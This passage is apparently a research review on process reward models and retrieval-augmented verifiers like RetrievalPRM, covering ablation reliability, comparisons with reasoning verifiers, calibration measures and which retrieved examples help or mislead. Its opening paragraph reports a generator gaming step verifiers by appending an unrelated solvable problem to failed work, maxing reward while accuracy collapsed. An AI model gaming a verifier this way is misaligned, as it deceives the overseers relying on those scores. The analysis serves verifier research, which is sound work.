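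The same experiments show that a generator can exploit a verifier that has a respectable F1. Without strict rules on answer format, the generator learned to follow its failed attempt with an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the verifiers approved the whole text. Rewards from both step verifiers reached their maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems dropped to near zero. ProcessBench contains no solutions that a generator has adapted to deceive the verifier, so RetrievalPRM's score is weak evidence of how well it would resist such exploitation. Zhu and colleagues tested it only on ProcessBench, not in best-of-N selection, search or training.

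### How firm is the result?

Zhu and colleagues report no confidence intervals. A rough calculation from the number of test cases, treating the versions' results as independent, gives a 95% margin of about 2.5 points for the difference between two average F1 scores. The 5.9-point gain from using both kinds of reference is well outside that margin. The 0.8-point gain from adding reference steps to reference problems is well inside it, and the two-point gap between problems alone and steps alone is also inside it. Comparing the versions case by case would narrow the margin, but accounting for variation between training runs would widen it. Zhu and colleagues also chose among four batch sizes and five learning rates without saying which data guided the choice. If they used ProcessBench, the scores are somewhat too high.

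Scores also depend on the cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the benchmark's procedure is to pick the cut-off that gives the best F1 on GSM8K and keep it for the harder sets. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* used the MATH set to pick its cut-off, so scores from different papers are not always strictly comparable. Results for RetrievalPRM at many cut-offs would show whether the full system separates good from bad work better than the version with reference problems alone, or is only stricter.

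The possible overlap between the pool and the MATH part of ProcessBench probably does not explain the gain. MATH improved least, but it should have improved most if the gain came from retrieving the test problems themselves. Without MATH, the average gain from retrieval is 6.6 points instead of 5.9. The overlap could still have raised the MATH scores of all four versions, since they share training data, and this is another reason to distrust the comparison with 56.5.

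No one appears to have replicated the ablation or published a direct follow-up. BoostStep, a 2025 system, also shows similar solved steps to a model that judges reasoning, but it does not repeat the experiment. Later papers mostly cite RetrievalPRM as earlier work, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) does. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a baseline for both ProcessBench and best-of-N selection, but does not include a version of RetrievalPRM without references, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of retrieval.

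### Verifiers that work through the solution

RetrievalPRM's score of 65.8 was high for an open PRM in early 2025. It now competes with verifiers that write out their reasoning, some of which also run code. The next table compares several of these on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, and on the whole benchmark. None of the others retrieves reference problems.

| Verifier | Omni-MATH, flawed | Omni-MATH, correct | Average F1 |
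|---|---|---|---|
| RetrievalPRM, 7B | 52.8 | 62.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard prompt | 53.8 | 73.4 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, improved prompt, four votes | 63.1 | 71.4 | 72.2 |
| GenPRM, 7B | 68.8 | 79.7 | 74.3 |
| GPRM, 14B | 72.5 | 78.3 | 75.8 |
| o1-mini | 74.8 | 91.7 | 87.9 |

The Qwen3-8B results come from Zhou and colleagues, who used the model without training it as a verifier. With the benchmark's standard prompt, it matched RetrievalPRM's average and accepted far more of the correct Omni-MATH solutions. A better prompt raised its average to 69.9, and a majority vote over four checks raised it to 72.2. Part of this performance comes from general progress in language models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the model RetrievalPRM started from, scored only 19.9 when prompted to judge solutions.

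GenPRM adds a calculation to the written check. For each step, it analyses the reasoning, writes a short Python program to test it, runs the program, reads the output and gives a verdict. On Tim's cable bill, such a program could compute 20 × 80%, provided that the analysis had established that the bundle contains two services. Zhao and colleagues trained GenPRM on 23,000 examples made from MATH problems alone. By averaging several checks per step, the 7-billion-parameter version outscored a 72-billion-parameter PRM from the Qwen team, which scores 78.3.

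A verifier can also draw extra context from the solution itself. GPRM (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) takes as input the steps before and after the current one, along with its own verdicts on the earlier steps. It checks whether the current step is consistent with the earlier ones, is valid in itself, is used sensibly in later reasoning and serves the original problem. In the paper's analysis, showing the verifier the later steps reduced how often it misplaced the first error, from 37.6% of cases to 15.7%. Many of the mistakes made without them came from exploratory steps that looked wrong until later steps used them.

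OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model released in 2024, still has the highest score in Zhang, Jiao and colleagues' comparison. Zhu and colleagues left it out of theirs, where only QwQ-32B-Preview, at 71.5, beat RetrievalPRM.

GenPRM and GPRM beat RetrievalPRM on both flawed and correct Omni-MATH solutions, so stricter grading does not explain their advantage there. On GSM8K, however, RetrievalPRM scored 74.6, compared with 73.7 for GenPRM and 69.7 for the standard Qwen3-8B prompt. Retrieving labelled examples can apparently compete with explicit reasoning when the pool contains close matches, but the comparison is loose because the verifiers also differ in their underlying models and training.

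Two other reasoning verifiers were tested outside ProcessBench. Shi and Jin (2025) used reinforcement learning to train *Heimdall*, a model that reasons at length about whether a final answer is correct. Training raised its accuracy at judging solutions to the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, from 62.5% to 94.5%, and a majority vote over many checks raised it to 97.5%. Shi and Jin had used the 2024 problems to choose the best version of the model, but it still reached about 96% with voting on the 2025 competition.

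*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines two checks, one working forward from the premises and one working backward from the conclusion, and both can run Python. When its 4-billion-parameter verifier chose among 128 candidate answers on MATH500, a 500-problem set, 79.0% of its choices were correct, compared with 72.4% for the base model reasoning without the agentic procedure. The full procedure averaged 8,349 tokens (word fragments) and 323 seconds, compared with 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for the base model.

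Retrieval may be faster because RetrievalPRM outputs only a single character per step. It must process a long prompt each time, but language models process text much faster than they generate it. No published test compares the approaches using equal amounts of computation.

### Does retrieval still add anything?

No published experiment shows whether retrieved reference problems improve a verifier that already reasons at length or uses tools. The benefit would probably be smaller, because RetrievalPRM has to answer "+" or "-" immediately, and a worked example in the prompt may substitute for steps it cannot work through itself. A model that can write out the conversion of 5.5 minutes into seconds has less need for an example that converts 7.8 minutes.

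But reasoning verifiers still miss many errors, particularly in harder mathematics. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and had experts label every step. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 37.3 at finding the first error in these solutions, down from 78.3 on the same task in ProcessBench, while GPT-5 scored 69.7. The weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) replaces ProcessBench with this benchmark and another with longer solutions. In its test, the newer GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 on the easier task of labelling each step, about the same as GPT-5.

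*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) finds similar leniency when models check advanced proofs. Two models, gpt-oss-120b and Intern-S2-Preview-35B, accepted more than 95% of valid proofs, but correctly rejected only 32.0% and 30.7% of flawed ones when they also had to give the right reasons. For such proofs, rejecting somewhat more correct work would be acceptable if the verifier caught many more errors. Reference steps moved RetrievalPRM in that direction.

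*AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models find errors in reasoning about sound recordings, gives some indirect evidence that stronger verifiers can benefit from examples. Worked examples in the prompt mainly helped the more capable models, while weaker ones such as Qwen2-Audio-7B did better without them. The paper compared prompts with and without examples, but did not test whether examples similar to the problem being checked work better than arbitrary ones.

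## Do reference problems make a verifier's scores better calibrated?

F1 depends only on which side of the cut-off each score falls. If a verifier raised all its scores of 0.82 to 0.99, its F1 would usually stay the same. This change is harmless if the score is used only to accept or reject steps, but it matters if the score is used to decide how much computation to spend on a problem or whether a person should check the work. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy and F1 for RetrievalPRM but not calibration, so their results do not show whether references make scores more trustworthy as probabilities. The available evidence comes from PRMs without retrieval and from other tasks in which language models receive worked examples.

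### Measuring calibration

A verifier is well calibrated if about 80% of the steps that it scores near 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups *n* scores into *B* bins, compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct items there, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{average score}_b - \text{share correct}_b\bigr|$$

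The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each score *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a correct item and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose that three verifiers score the same ten solutions, of which four are correct and six are wrong.

| Verifier | Score for the four correct | Score for the six wrong | ECE | Brier |
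|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

Verifier A ranks the solutions perfectly. In best-of-N selection it would always pick a correct one, and a cut-off of 0.9 would classify all ten correctly. But its scores are very badly calibrated, because it gives 0.85 to six solutions that are all wrong. With bins 0.1 wide, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.53.

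Verifier B's scores do not separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, yet its ECE is zero because 40% of the solutions are correct. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out this weakness of binned measures in *Know What You Don't Know*. The Brier score penalises B for failing to separate the solutions, but still ranks it ahead of A, even though A is much more useful for choosing answers. A study of references therefore needs a measure of ranking as well as both measures of calibration.

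### How far off are process reward models?

Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong open PRM, on partial solutions from six generators. They had each generator complete its partial solutions many times and compared the PRM's score with the share of completions that reached the right answer. The ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500 and from 0.24 to 0.51 on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and most of the error was overestimation.

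Such errors are costly when the score sets a budget. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the number of attempts needed for a probability *C* of at least one success is

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

rounded up. For *C* = 0.99, a *p* of 0.9 calls for 2 attempts and a *p* of 0.1 for 44. When Park and colleagues set budgets with the PRM's original scores, the procedure made about one attempt per MATH500 problem, and Llama-3.1-8B solved 46.7%. A fixed budget of 64 attempts gave 64.4%. After recalibration, the model solved 62.2% with about 23 attempts on average. Some of this recovery comes from deliberate caution, because the recalibrated PRM supplied a low estimate of *p* instead of a middle one.

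The size of the reported errors also depends on what "correct" means. Llama-3.2-1B solved only 0.4% of the AIME problems in a single attempt, but it could still write a valid first step. A PRM score of 0.95 would be right for such a step, but far too high as an estimate of the generator's chance of solving the problem. RetrievalPRM was trained on labels for the correctness of steps, so its calibration should be measured against such labels, and the AIME figures may be poor evidence of it.

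Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate two sources of error. Let *r* be the PRM's score, *q*₁ the chance of success for the generator that produced the training labels, and *q*₂ the chance for the generator now in use:

$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

If the PRM gives 0.85 to a step from which the first generator succeeds 80% of the time and the second 30%, its score is 0.55 too high for the second generator. The PRM's error on the first generator accounts for 0.05 of this, and the change of generator accounts for the other 0.50. In their experiments with problems that include images, errors on familiar problems centred on zero when the generator stayed the same. They were much larger on a set of geometry problems left out of training. Switching to a weaker generator produced overestimates even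 on familiar problems.

References could plausibly reduce the first kind of error by showing the verifier how similar problems work. They would do little to reduce the second unless the reference pool contained attempts by the current generator.

The usual remedies adjust a PRM's scores without references. Temperature scaling divides every logit gap by the same constant, which can pull all scores towards 0.5 but cannot lower them more for an AIME problem than for an easy one. Park and colleagues found that temperature scaling and similar corrections typically failed on AIME, and they did better by retraining the PRM's output layer to predict a range of success probabilities for each partial solution. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) improved on that method for PRMs that already ranked solutions reliably, again using the PRM's internal state.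 References in the prompt could also change each score by a different amount, but none of these studies tried them.

### Why references might help

The simplest reason is that labelled examples show what the labels mean and how strictly to apply them. For instance, "+" could mean that a step is fully justified or only that it has no visible mistake. If clarifying the labels is the main benefit, a few fixed examples should work as well as retrieved ones, and a verifier already trained on thousands of labels should gain little.

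References might also help by showing how often similar steps are correct. If eight of the ten most similar steps in the pool are correct, a nearest-neighbour estimate for the new step is 0.8. If references help this way, similar ones should work better than random ones, more of them should help, and shuffling their labels should remove the benefit. But estimates from a few references are crude. When 80% of similar steps are correct, three retrieved steps will all be correct about half the time, giving an estimate of 1. References may also show how often a kind of step goes wrong without showing whether the new one did, because similar wording is weak evidence of similar correctness. For example, "20 × 80% = 16" and "10 × 80% = 8" look alike, but only one of them is the right step for Tim's cable bill.

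Zhu and colleagues favour another explanation, that references act as a warm-up connecting an unfamiliar question with familiar ones. This is plausible because Qiao and colleagues found that their PRM had no systematic bias on familiar problems. If the explanation is right, calibration should improve mainly on unfamiliar problems. Some of the improvement should remain even if the references' labels are hidden, because the worked solutions would still show how to approach the problem.

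Finally, references can change how many errors the verifier expects. Bayes' rule shows what an ideal verifier would do with that expectation:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = L \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Here *π* is the expected share of correct steps and *L* is how strongly the step itself suggests that it is correct. Suppose *L* = 4. If *π* is 0.5, the score is 0.80. If the references raise *π* to 0.9, the score is 0.97, and if they lower it to 0.2, the score is 0.50. All three scores can be reasonable, but if half of all steps are in fact correct, only 0.80 is calibrated. If the references work this way, scores should rise and fall with the share of positive labels in the prompt. *π* adds the same amount to the logit gap of every step judged with the same *π*, so changing it acts like a change of cut-off and cannot improve the ranking of those steps.

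The labels RetrievalPRM uses may be unrepresentative. PRM800K's surplus of convincing wrong solutions could make errors seem too common, and Math-Shepherd's lenient labels could make them seem too rare. Even if the pool is representative, the two or three problems retrieved from it may not be.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed how strongly the examples in a prompt could bias GPT-3. The smallest version tested was given four labelled film reviews before classifying new ones. When three positive examples were followed by a negative one, it classified nearly 90% of the new reviews as negative, so the last label outweighed the majority. Another prompt biased it towards "positive", but raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68 brought its accuracy to 94%, which shows that the scores already separated the reviews well and only the cut-off was wrong.

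To correct the bias, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues first replaced the new review with "N/A". In one example, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 0.618, where an unbiased model would give 0.5. They then divided later probabilities for "positive" by 0.618 and those for "negative" by 0.382, and rescaled the two to add up to 1. This turns a score of 0.70 into 0.59. They called the method contextual calibration, but noted that they aimed to remove bias between answers, not to match confidence with accuracy.

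RetrievalPRM's prompt puts labelled reference steps directly before the target step, where a bias towards recent labels would have the most effect. Training should reduce this bias, because a model that repeated the last label would often be wrong. Newer models may also be less prone to it than GPT-3.

### What happens to calibration in other tasks

More examples do not steadily improve calibration. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA models zero to eight randomly chosen examples. On film reviews, one example raised the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60.7% to 93.0%, but also raised its ECE from 0.083 to 0.163. With eight examples, accuracy was 96.4% and ECE had fallen to 0.080. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, ECE rose from 0.036 to 0.231 with one example and was still 0.191 with eight. On news classification,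 the first example lowered ECE from 0.261 to 0.043.

These results suggest that RetrievalPRM's scores may be poorly calibrated, because Zhu and colleagues tested it with at most a few reference problems, and calibration was often worst in that range. Calibration was also better with varied examples. The smallest LLaMA model had an ECE of 0.064 with eight different film reviews, compared with 0.111 and 0.219 for two ways of repeating a single review. A retrieval pool with many solutions to the same problem could likewise fill a verifier's prompt with near-repeats.

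*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) comes closest to testing retrieval itself. On eight classification tasks, it compares examples chosen by cosine similarity with examples chosen at random. The next table gives ECE in percentage points, before any correction. The last two columns show averages over the three tasks that, like verification, require a yes-or-no judgment: whether a comment is toxic, whether a prompt is harmful, and whether a product review contains a counterfactual statement.

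| Model | All tasks, random | All tasks, similar | Yes-or-no tasks, random | Yes-or-no tasks, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 25.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 19.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 10.2 | 8.3 | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-IT | 20.9 | 18.0 | 18.2 | 19.6 |

Similar examples improved average calibration for all three models and for Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose ECE fell from 12.2 to 10.2 on four tasks. But on the yes-or-no tasks only Phi improved, and almost all of that improvement came from the harmful prompts. Some of the largest gains came from tasks with many possible labels, such as identifying what a user wants, where Phi's ECE fell from 21.2 to 10.7. Similar examples can narrow down a long list of labels, but a verifier chooses between only two, so the overall averages probably overstate how much retrieval would improve its calibration.

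A lower ECE can also come from higher accuracy alone. If a model is always 95% confident and references raise its accuracy from 70% to 80%, its ECE falls from 0.25 to 0.15, although its confidence is no more informative. Dhar and colleagues suggest something similar. When they varied the number of examples, accuracy typically rose, but ECE improved only mildly.

More examples may hide poor calibration on hard cases. In *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024), adding examples lowered ECE but not a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The paper's explanation is that examples make answers more reliable on questions the model can handle but can raise its confidence on questions it cannot answer. A verifier with the same tendency would become more confident about the errors it is least able to detect. Easy references might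 make this worse, since *Which Examples to Annotate for In-Context Learning?* (2023) conjectures that examples on which a model is already overconfident encourage more overconfidence.

Dhar and colleagues also found a more promising use for the examples. A language model reading a prompt can predict each example's label before reaching it. Their program, CalibFormer, compares these predictions with the true labels and uses the pattern of correct and incorrect predictions to adjust the model's confidence in its final answer. With similar examples, it reduced Phi's average ECE from 18.3 to 6.1 and Gemini's from 10.2 to 4.0, although it was trained on other models and tasks.

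The same idea could work for a verifier, whose references already have labels. If the verifier gave 0.9 to each of five reference steps and only three were correct, its 0.9 for the target step would be less trustworthy. However, CalibFormer's results come from prompts with several examples, and two or three references would provide few labels to check the verifier's scores against. Nobody appears to have tried the method on a verifier.

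### Examples for language-model judges

Judges without special training could be much better calibrated. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes them as systematically overconfident, which makes it hard to decide which cases to send to a human reviewer. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which tests 14 models, also finds gaps between confidence and accuracy. However, the studies that gave judges more examples did not measure calibration.

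Song, Zheng and Luo (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help Long-Context LLM Judges?*, had GPT-4o grade answers to 200 GSM8K problems from 1 to 10. The prompt held up to 128 randomly chosen examples, each containing another problem, an answer, and a rating and explanation that GPT-4o had written earlier. In a preliminary test on the whole GSM8K test set, two runs without examples disagreed on nearly half of the ratings. Adding examples made the ratings more consistent, though the improvement stopped by 64 examples. When the examples left out the ratings and explanations, adding more of them made almost no difference. This fits the idea that examples help by showing the judge how strict to be.

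Song and colleagues did not measure agreement with human graders or with the correct answers. To assess quality, they had GPT-4o compare its own judgments made with and without the examples. It preferred the judgments made with examples, increasingly so at 64 and 128 examples. This is weak evidence, since the same model wrote the examples, used them and assessed the result. Consistency does not imply calibration either, because a judge that gave every answer a 10 would be perfectly consistent. The largest prompts were about 50,000 tokens long.

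Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, added a single scored example to a judge's prompt and called it "calibration context", but they measured how often the judge gave the best of four answers the highest score. GPT-5.4 did this 71.7% of the time without an example and one to two points more often with one, which is within the margin of error for a single condition. An example from a different category, such as safety instead of mathematics, worked exactly as well as one from the same category. Once Lail and Markham averaged eight scores for each answer, the example made no real difference. It seems to have made the judge use its scale more consistently without adding knowledge about the question. Similarly, in the chatbot ratings of Plátek and colleagues, retrieved examples had helped no more than fixed ones.

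### Telling better calibration from a shifted cut-off

Reference steps made RetrievalPRM's verdicts stricter, which could reflect better probabilities or only a general shift towards "-". An experiment could distinguish the two by correcting the scores with and without references for any such shift, then comparing them. The test would be fairest with a verifier trained on prompts both with and without references, so that neither format is unfamiliar.

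The researchers would score each ProcessBench solution up to its first wrong step and record the logit gap *g* between "+" and "-". On half of the problems, they would then fit two numbers, *a* and *b*, separately for each kind of prompt:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a g + b)}}$$

The number *b* moves all scores up or down, and *a* spreads them out or draws them together. For example, with *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, a gap of 1.5 gives a score of 0.62 instead of 0.82. If references only shift the cut-off, both kinds of prompt should have about the same Brier score on the other half of the problems after this correction. Any remaining advantage from references would mean that they had changed some scores relative to others in a useful way.

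A harder test would fit *a* and *b* on GSM8K and evaluate them on Omni-MATH. A fixed correction learned on easy problems will probably fail there, as temperature scaling did on AIME. If the verifier stayed calibrated with references but not without them, the references would be improving calibration in a way that a better cut-off could not.

Ranking should be checked separately between problems and among candidates for the same problem. References might correctly lower every score on a hard problem, which would improve comparisons between problems but leave the order of that problem's candidates unchanged. This would help set budgets but not help best-of-N selection. The researchers should also report the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected at every cut-off. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates these two rates from human-labelled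 cases and adds confidence intervals. References that help the verifier tell correct steps from wrong ones would improve the trade-off between these rates, while a mere shift in scores would only move the verifier along the same trade-off curve.

Changing the references would then test the possible explanations:

- Random references would show whether similarity matters.
- Hidden or shuffled labels would show whether the benefit comes from the labels or from the worked solutions.
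- Prompts with 20%, 50% and 80% positive labels would show how far the mix alone moves the scores.
- Replacing the target step with "N/A", as Zhao, Wallace and colleagues did with film reviews, would measure the pull of the references when there is nothing to judge.

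## Which retrieved examples help, and which mislead?

RetrievalPRM searches for problems with similar wording. Zhu and colleagues concede that this is a weakness, because similarly worded problems can need different mathematics. *MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Apart from the variable names, x² + y² = 1 is equivalent to √(a² + b²) = 1. Yet retrieval models often rank x + y = 1, a different equation, as the closer match to x² + y² = 1 because it shares more symbols.

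Such a match could mislead a verifier. A solution to x + y = 1 can correctly replace y with 1 − x. If the prompt marks that step as correct with a "+", the verifier may accept the same replacement for x² + y² = 1, where it is wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that RetrievalPRM did slightly worse with three reference problems than with fewer. They suspect that the longer prompt contributes, and that their pool runs out of relevant problems, which makes the later references more likely to cause misjudgments.

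### Searching by step

Two very different problems can contain nearly the same step. *BoostStep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches for steps directly, mainly to help a language model solve problems. The researchers wanted examples that help with single steps because GPT-4o-mini, given correct solutions for comparison, attributed 99.2% of GPT-4o's errors to particular steps rather than the overall approach.

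Their bank of examples comes from PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset that RetrievalPRM also uses. GPT-4o re-divided the solutions so that each step contains one complete piece of reasoning. On problems from AMC 12, a US school competition, GPT-4o reached 63.0% with these steps and 56.5% with steps cut at every full stop.

BoostStep needs to search for examples of a step that the model has not written yet, so it has the model draft the step without help, searches the bank with the draft, and has the model write the step again with the closest match in the prompt. Searching with the previous step instead gave 57.2% on AMC 12, and searching with the problem and all the earlier steps gave 56.5%.

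The search uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives rare ones more weight, and compares texts by cosine similarity. In one pair of problems from the paper, the questions have a similarity of 0.01, but two of their steps have a similarity of 0.81. Both steps square x + 1/x to get x² + 2 + 1/x². RetrievalPRM would probably miss this match because it searches for steps only within the problems whose wording is most similar.

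That restriction is meant to keep out steps that look similar but come from unrelated problems. BoostStep addresses the same risk by showing the matched step with its problem and the steps before it, which RetrievalPRM leaves out.

A verifier can search with the step it is checking, so it doesn't need to draft one. But if that step is wrong, the verifier will be searching for steps that resemble the mistake. The wrong step in the solution to Tim's cable bill would match a correct calculation for a single item, and the verifier could treat the match as evidence that the step is right. Having the verifier write its own version of the step and search with both might be safer, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not test this.

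### Helping a judge and helping a solver

Most of BoostStep's evidence concerns solving problems, but one experiment also gave similar steps to a model that judges. The experiment used a tree search in which GPT-4o proposed several next steps and GPT-4o-mini, the critic, decided which to pursue. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model that saw similar steps | AMC 12 | AMC 10 | MATH500 | Average |
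|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 58.7 | 59.0 | 77.8 | 65.2 |
| Critic only | 61.6 | 60.4 | 78.2 | 66.7 |
| Solver only | 64.4 | 62.2 | 79.2 | 68.6 |
| Both | 65.2 | 63.6 | 79.4 | 69.4 |

Examples for the critic added 1.5 points when the solver had none and 0.8 points when the solver had its own. Examples for the solver alone added 3.4 points. On MATH500, the gain from the critic's examples is only two problems out of 500, and the paper reports no repeated runs, although the search involves random sampling. The experiment counts correct final answers, so it does not measure how many more errors the critic caught.

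Even so, unlike the RetrievalPRM experiments, it tests a critic that is an ordinary language model not trained to use references. Adding references to the critic's prompt seems to have helped a little.

The clearest signs that retrieved examples can do harm come from using them to solve problems. On the hardest MATH problems, GPT-4o scored 50.7% without examples, 52.2% with the most similar whole problem, and 46.3% with the fourth most similar. On AMC 12, the corresponding scores were 53.6%, 56.5%, and 52.2%. When the examples were similar steps instead of whole problems, even the fourth most similar raised accuracy above the score without examples, to 52.2% on the hard MATH problems and 61.6% on AMC 12.

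Using whole problems as examples did more harm when DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, attempted AIME problems and the examples were easier. Its accuracy fell from 75.6% to 65.6% on the 2023 contest and from 80.0% to 70.0% on the 2024 contest. When the examples were similar steps instead, its accuracy rose by 2.2 points on each contest. Each contest has only 30 problems, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran each contest three times, so the loss is three problems per run. The gain is two more correct answers out of 90, which could easily be chance.

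These losses may not carry over to verifiers. A solver can copy an unsuitable method from an example, whereas a verifier only has to check the method it is given. But a verifier might make other mistakes, such as rejecting a valid solution because its method differs from the example's.

### How much a threshold helps

BoostStep shows no example when the best match has a similarity below 0.7, whereas RetrievalPRM always shows its closest matches.

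The 0.7 threshold seems to have made little difference. GPT-4o scored 62.3% on AMC 12 and 60.4% on AMC 10 when it was always shown the closest step, and 63.0% and 60.4% with the threshold. Perhaps few matches fell below 0.7, or weak matches between steps do little harm. A threshold might be more useful for whole problems, where weak matches lowered accuracy.

The 0.7 threshold applies only to BoostStep's own search method, because another encoder, or an added step such as PCA, can give the same two texts a very different similarity. Developers would have to choose a threshold for their own encoder by checking how the verifier's accuracy on held-out problems varies with the similarity of its references.

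A threshold also removes only the references that look different. The solution to x + y = 1 would pass, because it looks right.

### Pairs that look alike but earned different marks

A near miss can be useful if the prompt also shows how it differs from the correct step. For Tim's bill, the prompt might contain "the bundle costs 10 × 80% = 8", marked wrong, next to "the bundle costs 20 × 80% = 16", marked right, with a note that the bundle has two services.

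*Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to short written answers from students and teachers. Its system, GUIDE, looks for pairs of answers with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 but different marks. A language model writes a rationale for why each answer earned its mark and not the one above or below. GUIDE then tests sets of 4 to 16 examples on a validation set, favours sets with many of these close pairs, and uses the best set to write new rationales. It repeats this for five rounds. The next table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

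| Choice of examples | Physics | Chemistry | Teacher education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Nearest neighbours (Sentence-BERT) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Fixed set, with expert rationales where available | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| BRIDGE | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| GUIDE | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Retrieving the most similar answers was hardly better than choosing at random. It scored three points higher on physics, the same on chemistry, and seven points lower on teacher education. On chemistry, a fixed set of examples with expert rationales scored eleven points higher than the most similar answers.

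GUIDE scores 0.92 on physics, against 0.75 for random examples, but contrasting pairs alone don't explain the lead, because GUIDE also optimises the whole set and rewrites the rationales. On chemistry, GUIDE scores eleven points higher than the fixed set. BRIDGE, an earlier method that optimises examples without looking for contrasting pairs, achieves seven of those points. The pairs and the new kind of rationale together add the other four, which is five or six answers in a test set of about 140.

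GUIDE's lead over BRIDGE in physics is less clear because BRIDGE's reported figures conflict. The paper reports an accuracy of 0.90 and an error rate of 0.19, but each physics criterion is either met or not met, so the two should add up to 1. GUIDE leads by two points if the accuracy is right and by about eleven if the error rate is right.

GUIDE also has an advantage over a verifier for new problems, because all its examples answer the same question as the answer being graded. They work more like a marking scheme than like reference problems. Once GUIDE has found a good set, it uses that set for every answer instead of retrieving examples for each one. The shared question may matter a lot. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), which is about judging search results, cites an earlier comparison of seven ways to choose examples. That comparison found that examples should come from the same search query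 as the item being judged, though it tested only one model.

### Choosing examples by their effect on the reward model

*RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models with contrasting examples from other questions. The models had to identify which of two responses people prefer in Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four Indian languages with little training data. Each example paired a good response with a bad one, mostly in better-resourced languages such as Hindi.

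RELIC trains the retriever and leaves the reward model unchanged. For each training response, it pairs each of the 25 nearest good examples with each of the 25 nearest bad ones, giving 625 pairs. The reward model then scores the response with each pair in its prompt. The best pair is the one that gives a good response its highest score or a bad response its lowest. The retriever learns to rank that pair first, so it selects examples by their effect on the score instead of their resemblance to the response.

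Across 24 combinations of language, dataset and reward model, average accuracy was 52.7% without examples, 51.7% with random examples, 55.3% with nearest neighbours and 65.0% with RELIC. Guessing would give 50%. Nearest neighbours still lowered accuracy in seven of the 24 cases. The largest drop was for Santali on a dataset of helpful and harmless replies, from 61.00% to 54.66%.

Part of RELIC's gain comes from the better-resourced languages. On one dataset, a retriever trained only for relevance, with examples from the target language, averaged 57.8%. Training it on contrasting pairs instead raised the average to 64.3%. Adding examples from other languages alone raised it from 57.8% to 64.1%, and making both changes raised it to 68.1%.

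This is the best evidence that contrast helps a reward model, and that the model can benefit from examples without training on them. It is uncertain whether this applies to mathematics, because these reward models started close to guessing and judged preferences about safety and helpfulness, not the validity of reasoning. RELIC also retrieves different examples for each of the two responses, so some of the difference in scores may come from the examples rather than the responses.

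Retrieved examples can lower grading accuracy even when they include expert explanations. *Enhancing LLM-Based Short Answer Grading with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chu, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents GradeRAG, a system that retrieves scored answers from school students, each with an expert's reasons for the score, and can add teaching documents. Without the documents, three scored examples raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy from 43% to 68% in grading knowledge of core scientific ideas. But accuracy fell from 53% to 42% for scientific practices, and from 63% to 51% for concepts shared across the sciences.

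The test sets are small, with 31 to 47 answers per question, so one answer can shift a result by two or three percentage points. The scores are also uneven, and on one question 44 of 47 answers earned the same score for shared concepts. Examples chosen to cover every possible score can make rare scores look common, which would produce mistakes of this kind even if each example were relevant and well explained.

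### Wrong labels in the pool

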